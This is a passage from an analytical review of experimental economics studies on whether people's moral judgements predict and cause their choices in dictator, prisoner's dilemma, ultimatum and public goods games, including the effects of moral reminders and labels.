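Capraro and Rand found that 80.7% of one group called cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma right, and that about 35% of a separate group cooperated. If both groups represent the same population, at least about 46% of that population, the difference between the two figures, would defect despite calling cooperation right.

The two percentages leave open whether people who call cooperation right are any more likely to cooperate than people who don't. That depends on which 350 people cooperate:

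| Who cooperates | Of the 807 who call it right | Of the 193 who do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Only people who call it right** | 350 (43%) | 0 (0%) |
| **Both groups equally often** | 282 (35%) | 68 (35%) |
| **Everyone who does not call it right, and some who do** | 157 (19%) | 193 (100%) |

The last row describes a very strange population, but the percentages fit it as well as they fit the other two.

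Even in the first row, people's answers would predict their choices poorly. The correlation would be only 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match, because more than half of the people who call cooperation right would still defect. When four people in five give the same answer, their answers can't explain much of the difference in their choices. To find out how judgements and choices are linked, researchers have to ask the same people about both, preferably with a question that people disagree on more.

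Getting answers and choices from the same people creates other problems. Answering first can change how people choose, as it did for Kurschilgen's students, and choosing first may change how they answer. Carlson and colleagues found a close correlation between people's standards and their gifts, but they measured both in the same experiment.

### Four weeks between the answers and the games

Bašić and Verrina (2024), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, reduced these problems by waiting about four weeks. Their 250 participants in Cologne first rated online every choice available in four games, once according to their own opinion and once according to society's. The scale had six points, from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate". For the ratings of society's opinion, the researchers used a version of Krupka and Weber's method and paid 30 cents for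 each rating that matched the most common one.

Between 23 and 30 days later, the participants came to a laboratory and played the four games for money. Nobody had told them beforehand that they would. One was an ordinary dictator game with €10. In another, the dictator had €12 and the recipient received only 60% of what the dictator sent, so sending nothing produced the largest total and sending €7.50 left both people with €4.50. The third was an ultimatum game, in which the researchers studied the smallest offers that responders would accept. In the fourth, an onlooker with €5 could pay €1 or €2 to take €3 or €6 from a dictator who had divided €10 with somebody else.

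People's own ratings correlated closely with the ratings they expected from society (0.65 to 0.76, depending on the game). But a participant's two ratings of the same choice differed in about half of all cases, which made it possible to separate their influences.

Some of the disagreement may be artificial, because the instructions told participants to give their own opinion "independently of the opinion of others", which might have encouraged them to look for differences. But invented differences would poorly predict what people did a month later, so they would tend to hide a link with behaviour rather than create one.

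The direction of the differences also depended on the situation. In the ordinary dictator game, people tended to judge selfish choices less harshly than they thought society would. When Bašić and Verrina asked other participants about dictators who had earned their money, or who were giving to a charity, these participants tended to judge selfish choices more harshly than they thought society would. Participants who were simply reporting society's view both times would have had no reason to answer this way.

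### How much the ratings count

To compare the influence of money and the two ratings, Bašić and Verrina combined Krupka and Weber's formula with the one that Capraro and Perc use. An action's score is

*β* × (money earned) + *γ* × (social rating) + *δ* × (personal rating),

where both ratings run from −1 to 1. The higher an action's score, the more likely a person is to choose it. The researchers estimated these weights from the 127 people who played in private:

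| Game | One euro (*β*) | One point of social rating (*γ*) | One point of personal rating (*δ*) | Value of one personal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dictator game** | 0.727 | 0.734 | 1.399 | €1.92 |
| **Dictator game with tax** | 0.338 | 0.628 | 0.765 | €2.26 |
| **Ultimatum game, responders** | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.819 | €1.59 |
| **Punishment by an onlooker** | 0.989 | 0.628 | 0.712 | €0.72 |

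The last column divides the personal weight by the weight of a euro. All the weights are statistically significant except that of the social rating in the ultimatum game. Responders' own views about which minimum demands are appropriate therefore help predict what they demand. This adds to the evidence that moral concerns play some part in rejections.

In the dictator game, moving from the bottom to the top of the personal scale was worth €3.85 to the average participant, and the same move on the social scale was worth €2.02. The sum, €5.87, is close to the $5.66 that Krupka and Weber estimated using the group's rating alone. The samples and currencies differ, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, a researcher who measures only the social norm may well attribute to it some of the influence of people's own standards.

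The weights also help to explain how people who agree about what is right can behave differently. Consider two dictators who both rate giving half as very appropriate (+1). Both also think that society would call half very appropriate and keeping everything very inappropriate. The first dictator personally rates keeping everything at −1 as well. The second rates it at −0.2, the mildest disapproval that the scale allows. Their reasons for giving half and for keeping everything add up as follows:

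| | First dictator | Second dictator |
|---|---|---|
| **For half: social rating** | 0.734 × 2 = 1.47 | 0.734 × 2 = 1.47 |
| **For half: personal rating** | 1.399 × 2 = 2.80 | 1.399 × 1.2 = 1.68 |
| **For half: total** | 4.27 | 3.15 |
| **For keeping everything: €5 more** | 0.727 × 5 = 3.64 | 0.727 × 5 = 3.64 |
| **Chance of giving half, if these are the only options** | 65% | 38% |

The first dictator will probably give half, and the second will probably keep everything. If the second had disapproved one step more strongly, at −0.6, giving half would have scored slightly higher, 3.71 to 3.64. Both dictators would have given the same answer in Capraro and Rand's survey, where people reported only which amount was right. Some of the gap between the 89% who call half right and the smaller number who give it may come from people who agree that half is right but see little wrong with giving less.

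Personal ratings improve predictions of people's choices but leave a lot unexplained, although Bašić and Verrina describe personal norms as highly predictive. The published measures of fit imply that, in the private dictator game, the full formula typically gave the amount a dictator chose a probability of about 16%, compared with 15% for the formula without the personal rating and 9% for a blind guess among the eleven amounts. In 52% of choices across the four games, people took an action they had given their highest rating. One reason for the modest fit is that the formula uses the same weights for everybody.

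### Choosing in front of others

The other 123 participants learned before playing that they would later have to stand up, say their first name and read out all their choices. In the dictator game, the weight on the social rating was 2.15 for this group, compared with 0.73 for people who played in private. The weights on the personal rating, 1.63 and 1.40, did not differ significantly. With the four games combined, the social weight was nearly twice as high for the public group as for the private group (0.97 and 0.51), while the personal weight was almost the same (0.94 and 0.93).

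This is some of the best evidence against the view that moral answers only report social norms. If the personal ratings were a second measure of what people thought society approved of, an audience should have made them matter more too. But the audience had no clear effect on the weight of the social ratings in the ultimatum game or the punishment game, so the evidence comes mainly from the two dictator games.

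The personal ratings might also predict choices because people are bad at guessing the social norm, in which case someone's own opinion could reflect the real norm better than their guess does. Bašić and Verrina checked this by replacing each participant's guess with the average guess. The personal weight in the private dictator game fell from 1.40 to 0.99 but remained statistically significant, so bad guessing explains at most part of the link.

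### Impressing the experimenter, being consistent and rating what one likes

People could give high-minded ratings online and make generous choices in the laboratory because they want to impress the researchers. To test this, Bašić and Verrina ran a further experiment with 208 people, some of whom played under strict anonymity. The experimenter stayed in another room and prepared sealed envelopes of money marked with seat numbers, and a randomly chosen participant handed them out. The experimenter knew what each seat had earned but not who sat there.

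The personal rating predicted choices in all four games under these conditions. Its weight in the dictator game was 1.37, compared with 1.09 in a new group that played under the ordinary procedure. If people had been trying to impress the experimenter, anonymity should have lowered the weight. The test can't detect people who want to help the researchers without getting credit, since they might give the expected answers anonymously too.

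A wish to be consistent is unlikely to explain the link between participants' answers and their choices after four weeks and more than 80 questions. At the end of the laboratory session, participants rated how well they remembered the online part on a scale from 1 to 7. Among those who gave a rating of 3 or less, the personal weight for all games combined was 1.01, at least as high as for the whole sample. People can't deliberately match answers that they have forgotten, although these participants may have remembered more than they realised.

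Participants might also have given the highest "moral" ratings to whatever they most wanted to do. Bašić and Verrina offer several arguments against this. If participants had rated choices this way, they should nearly always have chosen their top-rated one, but they did so only about half the time. Their personal ratings should also have already included the influence of money and social ratings, so adding those two should not have improved the prediction of their choices, yet both did.

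Personal ratings also predicted what people did in the 13% of cases where someone's top-rated choice lay outside the range between the most profitable choice and the one they thought society approved of most. For example, a dictator who thinks that society favours giving €5 might personally favour giving €6. Wanting money would lead this person to give less than €5, and wanting approval would lead them to give closer to €5, so neither motive explains the rating.

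The results show that ratings are not just a list of people's favourite choices, though what people like may still have some influence on their ratings. For example, a person who would enjoy having the €10 may judge keeping it a little more leniently, and then keep it.

### Judging before and after playing

Even if people mean what they say, they may change their minds to suit what they have done. Rustichini and Villeval (2014) looked for this in *Moral Hypocrisy, Power and Social Preferences* by asking 83 students in Lyon to mark the range of gifts they considered fair in economic games. At least a week later, the students played the same games for money and then marked the range again.

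Before playing, people on average judged a dictator's gift fair if it was between 24% and 58% of the money. They evidently regard many unequal divisions as fair, even though they name half when they can name only one amount. After playing, dictators lowered the smallest gift they considered fair from 22% to 15.8% on average. Proposers in the ultimatum game, where a low offer risks rejection, did not significantly change their judgements.

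Rustichini and Villeval interpret the dictators' change as moral hypocrisy. However, the recipients lowered the smallest gift they considered fair almost as much, from 26.3% to 20.7%, and they had made no choice in the dictator game to excuse. They had played the other two games, but much of the change probably came from experience of playing for real money. The researchers acknowledge that they could not control for experience.

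Differences between individuals provide better evidence of self-justification. The further a dictator's real gift fell below the amount they had said they would give, the more they lowered their standard of fairness. Dictators who gave more than the median showed no significant change, while those who gave less lowered their standards considerably, though on average not enough to make their own gifts count as fair. Again, the standard may have changed before the choice, because seeing real money may have persuaded some dictators that a small gift was fair, which may then have led them to give little.

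If people do adjust their answers, asking them after they choose will exaggerate how well the answers predict choices. This could affect *Personal norms in the online public good game* (Catola, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2021), which asked its questions after the game. Its 164 participants in the United Kingdom played a one-shot public goods game in groups of four. Each had 10 tokens, and every token put in the common pool returned 0.6 tokens to each member of the group.

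Participants' choices closely matched their moral judgements. About 65% contributed exactly as much as they said one ought to contribute. Only 26% contributed the amount they expected from others, and 25% the amount they thought others would call right. In a regression with all three answers, contributions were 0.99 tokens higher for each extra token people thought one ought to give, and 0.62 tokens higher for each extra token they expected from others. On average, participants thought that others gave less and had lower standards than they did themselves.

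Catola and colleagues checked for self-justification by asking 104 people who had not played the same questions. Their average answers did not differ significantly from the players' answers, so playing did not make people more lenient overall. But if stingy players lowered their standards by two tokens and an equal number of generous players raised theirs by two, the average would stay the same and the answers would match the contributions more closely. The 65% figure may therefore be too high.

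Other experiments have found little difference between asking people before they play and asking them afterwards. Plaß found no difference in how much people approved of fair shares. In *Norm Elicitation in Within-Subject Designs* (D'Adda, Drouvelis and Nosenzo, 2016), 204 people played a game in which a firm could bribe an official at a citizen's expense. Half of them rated bribery and its punishment before playing and half afterwards, and the two groups gave very similar ratings. Answering first did not noticeably change how people played either. Among those playing the firm, 32% of the people who answered first offered no bribe, compared with 27% of those who answered afterwards.

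The bribery result is weaker evidence about personal moral answers, because the experimenters paid people to match one another's ratings, which discourages excuses. Earlier studies they cite found self-serving shifts in unpaid fairness judgements, which are closer to the survey question.

### What I should do and what others should do

How well a moral answer predicts behaviour may also depend on whose behaviour the question is about. In *Distinguishing fast change in social norms and slow change in personal norms* (Batzke and Ernst, 2024), 365 German-speaking adults imagined being pianists preparing for a concert in a room with thin walls. Each day they could practise loudly, which helped them but disturbed two neighbours, or use headphones. This made the scenario a repeated three-player prisoner's dilemma. The participants believed the neighbours were real people, but the researchers had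 scripted the neighbours' choices.

At five points, participants said how strongly they believed that they themselves should use headphones, and that the others should. After 17 rounds, they decided how many of the next five days they would practise with headphones. Their beliefs about what they themselves should do predicted this decision well, with a standardised weight of 0.58, compared with only 0.02 for their beliefs about what the others should do. Beliefs about what others did or approved of did not add significantly to the prediction.

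By the end, participants were also stricter with others than with themselves. On a scale from 1 to 101, their average agreement that the others should use headphones was about 61, but only about 45 that they themselves should. In Capraro and Rand's survey, some participants probably took the moral question to be about their own duty, and others about anyone's. If people are also stricter with others than with themselves in one-shot games, the second group's answers would predict their own choices less well.

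In Batzke and Ernst's study, the neighbours mostly cooperated with some participants and mostly defected against others. Participants with cooperative neighbours later chose headphones more often, but the two groups' personal norms did not differ significantly at the end. Someone who knew only the participants' moral views would therefore have missed the neighbours' effect on their choices.

The experiment has clear limits as a guide to one-shot games. Participants played for imaginary practice points, could hope to influence their neighbours, and stated their norms immediately before the final decision. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* offers some support from four longer experiments with real groups in China and Spain. Personal norms tended to influence decisions the most and material payoffs the least, but those games were also repeated.

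Personal views can predict choices much less well where a strong custom exists, as among the Derung villagers in *A norm about harvest division*. No comparable custom governs an anonymous division of €10 in a laboratory, so people there may be freer to follow their own opinions.

### Why prediction is not causation

A judgement can predict a choice without influencing it. Suppose that half of a population is kind, and that 95% of the kind people call cooperation right and 60% cooperate, compared with 67% and 10% of the others. Within each half, people who call cooperation right are no more likely to cooperate than people who don't. Overall, 81% call cooperation right and 35% cooperate, as in Capraro and Rand's data. Yet in this example, 39% of the people who call cooperation right cooperate, compared with 17% of those who don't, because a larger share of the first group is kind.

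A researcher could predict how people in this population behave by asking them what is morally right. But persuading them that cooperation is right would not change how often they cooperated, because kindness produces both their answers and their choices.

A dislike of inequality could likewise explain the link between ratings and choices in Cologne. Bašić and Verrina's formula includes the money that players earned for themselves but has no separate term for inequality. Suppose that participants rated each gift by how equal it left the two people, and that those who minded inequality most judged selfish choices most harshly and also gave the most. Participants' ratings would then predict their gifts four weeks later and under complete anonymity. They would still often choose something other than their top-rated option, because they also wanted money. These predictions match the results without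 assuming that participants wished to do what is right. The labelling experiments are evidence against explaining choices in general by outcomes alone, but they do not show what produced the link in Cologne.

The situation can also affect both judgement and choice. In *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior*, 75 people rated the actions of fictional players and were paid for matching the majority's view. They judged selfish actions more leniently when these earned the player a larger bonus. A larger bonus also gives a real player more reason to be selfish. Harsher judgements would therefore go with less selfishness across low-bonus and high-bonus games, even if the bonus alone changed people's behaviour.

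Long-standing habits may also explain why ratings predict choices. The four-week gap ensures that a rating is not an excuse for a choice made in the laboratory, but years of earlier choices may still have shaped it. Someone who has rarely shared with strangers may have come to think that there is little wrong with keeping the money. Their rating would then predict their next choice because it was formed by many similar choices.

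Bašić and Verrina measured personal norms before people made their choices, but they acknowledge that they did not manipulate those norms. To learn whether a moral judgement affects a choice, researchers have to change the judgement without changing the money at stake or people's general kindness.

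## Whether changing the moral judgement changes the choice

If moral judgements influence choices, experimenters should be able to change what people do by reminding them of a judgement they already hold, or by changing the judgement itself. In Capraro and Perc's formula, a reminder raises *μ*, the weight a person gives to doing what is right, while changing the judgement alters *P*, how right each action seems.

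A player in the prisoner's dilemma who rates handing over the 10 cents at +1 and keeping them at −1 will keep them if *μ* is 3, because the moral difference is only 6 units. A reminder that doubled *μ* to 6 would raise the moral difference to 12, and the player would hand the money over. Calling the selfish option "cheating" could have the same effect by lowering its rating to −3, which would also raise the moral difference to 12 (3 × 4).

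However, a reminder can't move a player who sees nothing wrong with keeping the money, because that player rates both actions as morally the same and a larger *μ* makes no difference. Reminders should therefore push people towards what they already think is right, which may differ from person to person, while a label should push everyone towards the option it makes sound right. The labels in the Trade-Off Game changed people's judgements, since they reversed which division most people called right.

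### Asking what is right just before the choice

The simplest reminder is to ask people what is morally right just before they choose. Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues (2017), in *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, tried this with American users of Mechanical Turk. In their first study, some dictators with 20 cents went straight to the decision. Others first said what they personally thought was right, or what they thought their society considered right. The table compares people who answered a moral question with people who did not:

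| Choice | People | No moral question | Moral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dictator game: share of money given** | 282 | 21.2% | 30.6% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma: share who cooperated** | 257 | 32.9% | 48.0% |
| **Second dictator game, a few minutes after the question** | 172 | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| **Switch from one game to the other after the question** | 537 | 30.9% | 36.8% |

The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as Capraro and Rand's. If about 81% of these players would also have called cooperation right, asking the question closed about a third of the gap between judgement and behaviour. But if the three groups were about equal in size, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 28 percentage points. The evidence that the effect carries over from one game to another is weaker, because none of the four comparisons was significant by itself and the combined result was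 only just significant.

The question about society's view had about the same effect as the question about the player's own view, and the difference between them was not significant in either game. Players who think about what society considers right may well think about their own view too, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two affected their choices. Capraro and Perc nevertheless cite this research as evidence that people act on personal norms.

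The researchers also asked 1,662 people whether they would donate some of their 50-cent fee to charity. Some first answered a moral question, either whether it was right to help a stranger in need or what was right in a dictator game they did not play. They gave about 44% more than people who answered no moral question. Nobody had asked them how much they ought to donate, so they weren't just matching an amount they had already named.

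D'Adda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Krupka and Weber in which dictators also gave more after reporting their views about fairness. In their own bribery game, answering questions about bribery first had little effect. The largest difference was in how much citizens spent on punishing a firm for the biggest bribe, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The effect may have been small because the questions were about bribery in general rather than each choice in the game.

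### When people disagree about what is right

Nearly everyone favours sharing in the ordinary dictator game, so we would expect a question to increase giving whether it strengthened people's own convictions or only hinted at what the researchers wanted. The two explanations lead to different predictions when people disagree about what is right.

Kurschilgen assumes that a person's choice is a weighted average of what earns the most, what others do and what the person thinks right. Leaving out the influence of others, the formula is

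choice = (*w* × selfish choice + *m* × moral ideal) / (*w* + *m*),

where *w* is the weight on money and *m* the weight on morality. Put the selfish choice at 0. One dictator's ideal is +100, which means giving up money to raise the recipient's earnings, and another's is −100, which means giving up money to lower them for the sake of equality. If *w* is 3 and *m* is 1, they choose +25 and −25. If a reminder raises *m* to 2, they choose +40 and −40, so both become less selfish and the gap between them grows from 50 to 80.

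Among the students in Bonn, dictators' choices varied more with the moral questions than without them when the recipient was richer than the dictator, so that equality and a larger total conflicted. The standard deviation was 33 tokens without the questions and 44 with them. Among students who had seen how earlier dictators behaved, it rose from 28 to 37. Men who had answered the questions favoured a larger total more strongly, and women who had answered them made more equal choices.

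A general hint to be generous would not push people in opposite directions. The students saw their earlier answers while they played, so some may have wanted to look consistent. But their choices were on average 37 tokens closer to pure selfishness than those answers, so any wish to be consistent had limits.

A direct instruction can also have opposite effects on different people. Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2020), in *"Do the right thing" for whom?*, sorted 502 people into groups according to their opinions. Participants divided points between themselves and others, and between a member of their own group and a member of the other. They then made the same decisions again after reading "do what you think is morally right". On the whole they favoured their own group less the second time, but a noticeable minority favoured it more. Many people consider loyalty to their group a moral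 principle, so this fits the idea that participants were following their own views. But everyone first decided without the instruction, and some would probably have changed their choices on a second attempt anyway.

### Adding a sentence to the instructions

In *Promoting helping behavior with framing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza (2007) added one sentence to the end of the dictator game's instructions: "Note that he relies on you". Dictators who read it gave more, both in a classroom and in a regular experiment. Low offers became much rarer, according to *Note that he relies on you* (2007), a summary on the blog Natural Rationality.

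Brañas-Garza meant the sentence to make being selfish feel more morally wrong. But the sentence doesn't mention right or wrong, and it may have worked by making dictators think about the recipient. Someone who pictures a person waiting for the money may give more out of sympathy, without thinking about what is morally right.

Telling dictators what others think they should do has been less effective. Capraro and Perc describe an experiment by Arthur Schram and Gary Charness in which third parties advised dictators about the social norm. The advice increased giving only when the dictators' choices were public. In the study by Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues, however, asking dictators about society's view increased giving even though the recipient did not know who the dictator was. Perhaps people take a norm more seriously when they have to put it into words themselves.

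### Moral messages and how long they last

Ernesto Dal Bó and Pedro Dal Bó (2014), in *"Do the Right Thing": The Effects of Moral Suasion on Cooperation*, tested longer messages with 320 students at Berkeley. The students played 20 rounds of a two-person public goods game, with a new partner drawn from a group of eight each time. Each student had 10 points per round. Every point put in the joint account returned 0.7 points to each player, which left the giver 0.3 points worse off and raised the pair's total by 0.4.

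Contributions fell over the first ten rounds, as they usually do in such games. The computer then showed each group one of five messages. The Golden Rule message said that an action is moral if it treats others as you would like them to treat you. The utilitarian message said that an action is moral if it maximises everyone's total payoff. Both added that a person who did this would contribute all 10 points. The plain suggestion also recommended contributing all 10 but gave no moral reason.

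| Message | Change from round 10 to round 11, in points | Change from average of rounds 1–10 to average of rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Blank** | +0.54 | −0.82 |
| **Selfish people maximise their own payoffs** | −0.09 | −1.08 |
| **Plain suggestion** | +1.93 | −0.84 |
| **Golden Rule** | +3.27 | +0.01 |
| **Utilitarian** | +2.50 | +0.37 |

In round 11, the plain suggestion raised contributions, compared with the blank message, by about half as much as the Golden Rule did and about 70% as much as the utilitarian message did. Much of the immediate response to the moral messages may therefore have had nothing to do with morality. But over the following ten rounds, contributions were significantly higher with either moral message than with the suggestion.

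Moral messages raised contributions in the first few rounds, but by the last rounds contributions were no longer significantly higher than in the other groups. Students may have stopped caring about the message, or become unwilling to contribute after meeting partners who didn't.

A second experiment, with 136 students, supports the latter explanation. After each round, players could pay a quarter of a point to take one point from their partner. The Golden Rule message raised contributions by 3.11 points in the next round, about as much as before, but this time contributions were still 1.93 points above their round 10 level at the end. Punishment without the moral message did not prevent contributions from falling. The message's effect seems to have lasted when players could respond to a selfish partner without becoming selfish themselves.

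Other reminders have had no effect. In an experiment by Nina Mazar and colleagues, a moral reminder reduced cheating on a set of puzzles. Research teams later repeated the experiment 25 times, and the reminder did not reduce cheating in the main analysis, which covered 4,674 people. Results outside the laboratory are mixed too. Dal Bó and Dal Bó note that most field experiments with moral appeals to taxpayers found no effect, while Bilancini and colleagues cite a later experiment in which letters with a moral appeal reduced tax evasion.

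### Whether moral messages work through beliefs about the partner

A student who sees the Golden Rule may contribute because they think their partner, who has also seen it, will probably contribute too. Dal Bó and Dal Bó ran two more experiments to find out how much this matters.

In one experiment, members of the same group could see different messages, and students knew that any other member had at most a 50% chance of having seen the same one. The Golden Rule message raised contributions by 1.52 points, less than half of the original 3.27, so what students expected of others in their group explains some of the effect.

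In the other, 132 students knew that their partner had seen a blank message and that their partner did not know which message they had seen. Half saw the Golden Rule and half saw a blank message. The students who saw the Golden Rule had no reason to expect more from their partner, yet it raised their contributions by 2.10 points, compared with 0.26 for the blank message. Dal Bó and Dal Bó conclude that the message changes people's preferences as well as their beliefs.

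We can't use these figures to work out how much of the effect is due to each. The message worked better when the partner had certainly not seen it than when the partner might have. If expectations were the only difference between the two experiments, it should have worked less well. This may have happened by chance, or because students in the last experiment had only one more round to play.

Dal Bó and Dal Bó also leave open whether the messages changed what students thought was right or made them care more about doing it. A message that defines a moral action and then names the amount to contribute could easily do both.

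### Moral names in the prisoner's dilemma

*Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, by Mieth, Buchner and Bell, reports two experiments. Only the second found that moral labels increased cooperation, so the evidence for this effect is weaker than it first appears. In the first, 98 participants each played 20 rounds, with a different partner each time, and the labels "I cooperate" and "I cheat" did not significantly increase cooperation.

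The partners were in fact computer programs, half of which cooperated whatever the moral labels were. Participants could therefore learn that the labels did not make their partners more cooperative. This may be why the labels had no effect, if such labels work mainly by raising people's hopes that their partner will cooperate.

In the second experiment, with 93 people, the moral names did increase cooperation. But the programmed partners also fined anyone who cheated them between 10 and 90 cents. Cheating a cooperative partner earned 20 cents and then cost about 50 on average, if all the fines were equally likely. Since half the partners cooperated, cheating lost about 15 cents a round, while cooperating broke even. The names increased cooperation only when cooperating also earned more than cheating.

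The moral names did increase punishment in both experiments, which suggests that they changed how participants judged a partner who cheated. That judgement may have affected how people responded to somebody else's defection more than whether they defected themselves. Capraro, Halpern and Perc's review lists this work as evidence that moral words affect cooperation but omits the first experiment's null result.

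Mieth, Buchner and Bell report that in most other experiments, people cooperated more when the options had moral labels. In an early experiment, however, people cooperated less when the options were called "cooperation" and "competition" than when they were labelled with letters. The researchers suspected that the words had made the payoffs easier to understand.

Names for the whole game, such as "community game", may work largely through beliefs, as Fehr and Schmidt suggested. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* reports that the name seems to affect whether people expect the other player to cooperate. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found that a name had an effect when both players chose at once, but not when they chose in turn and the second player knew what the first had done. In *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in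 the dictator game*, Goerg and colleagues (2020) found that framing affected choices only in the first of these games. We would expect both results if a friendly name mainly makes people more hopeful that their partner will cooperate.

But letting players know their partner's choice may change which norm they attend to, as well as their beliefs. In the strategy method, players say in advance how they would respond to each choice the partner could make. *Norm shifts under the strategy method* reports that players cooperate less under this method than would be expected from their beliefs, because it draws their attention away from a norm of giving half and towards a norm of matching the other player. If choosing in turn has a similar effect, a friendly name might make no difference because players are focused on matching their partner, even if the name would otherwise have changed what they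 thought was right.

Direct measurements are also inconclusive. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* measured how much people cared about others' earnings and what they expected others to do in public goods games. Both measures predicted how much people contributed, but the framing itself had mixed effects.

### What each design can exclude

A moral question or message could change behaviour without any help from moral judgement. It might make people more hopeful about their partner, show them what the experimenter wants, or make them think more about the other person. The table shows which of these could explain the main results:

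| Result | Hopes about the partner | Demand effects | Thinking more about the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral question raises dictator giving** | No | Yes | Possibly |
| **"Note that he relies on you" raises dictator giving** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Golden Rule outperforms a plain suggestion** | Yes | In part | Yes |
| **Golden Rule works although the partner saw a blank message** | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
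| **Moral questions drive dictators further apart** | No | Only as a wish to be consistent | Unlikely |

Dictator games rule out beliefs about a partner's choice as an explanation, but not demand effects. Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues accept that a demand effect may have produced their results, but argue that this is not a problem because people who respond to such cues are sensitive to norms. That sensitivity doesn't show that people acted on their own judgement, and neither does the effect of the labels in the Trade-Off Game.

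The plain suggestion is a better check on demand effects because it recommended the same contribution as the moral messages. The students also knew that the computer had picked their message at random, which should have made it seem less like a request. But "You could consider" is milder than a statement about what is moral, so students may still have felt more pressure to follow the moral messages. Dal Bó and Dal Bó did not include the suggestion in the experiment where partners had seen a blank message, so neither experiment rules out both beliefs and demand effects as explanations.

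The moral question is less likely than Brañas-Garza's sentence to have worked by making people think more about the other person. All the dictators in the study by Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues had already worked out which choice would earn the recipient the most, so they could hardly have overlooked the recipient's interests. But those who skipped the moral question answered no other question in its place, so the pause to reflect might itself have had some effect.

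The Bonn experiment is the best evidence that people's own judgements play a part, because thinking more about recipients would be unlikely to make some dictators pay to reduce recipients' earnings. A stronger test would ask one group of dictators what is right, simply suggest to a second group that they share, and ask a third group a neutral question that takes as much thought. If the moral question had the largest effect and moved people towards their own differing answers, the rival explanations could account for little of that effect.

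### How asking distorts the link between answers and choices

If a moral question changes the choice that follows, researchers who ask it first will overstate how closely people normally follow their judgements. The question can even create a link where there was none. Suppose that 80 of 100 people call cooperation right, and that 35% of them cooperate when nobody has asked them about it, as do 35% of the other 20. Now suppose that the question persuades 15 more people to cooperate, all of them people who call it right:

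| | Cooperate without the question | Cooperate after the question |
|---|---|---|
| **80 who call cooperation right** | 28 (35%) | 43 (54%) |
| **20 who do not** | 7 (35%) | 7 (35%) |

If a researcher asked people what was morally right before they chose, those who called cooperation right would cooperate far more often than the others. This would be true only of people who had just answered the question.

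This probably affects some of the closest matches between judgement and behaviour. Fewer of Carlson and colleagues' participants might have met their own standard if nobody had asked them to state it just before they chose. The effect may not be large, since Plaß found that asking a brief question beforehand made no significant difference to how many people gave a fair share.

Asking the moral question after the game avoids this problem but lets people use their answer to justify what they did. Putting a few unrelated tasks between the question and the game may not be enough, because the effect of the question lasted into a second game. A delay of several weeks, like Bašić and Verrina's, is safer.
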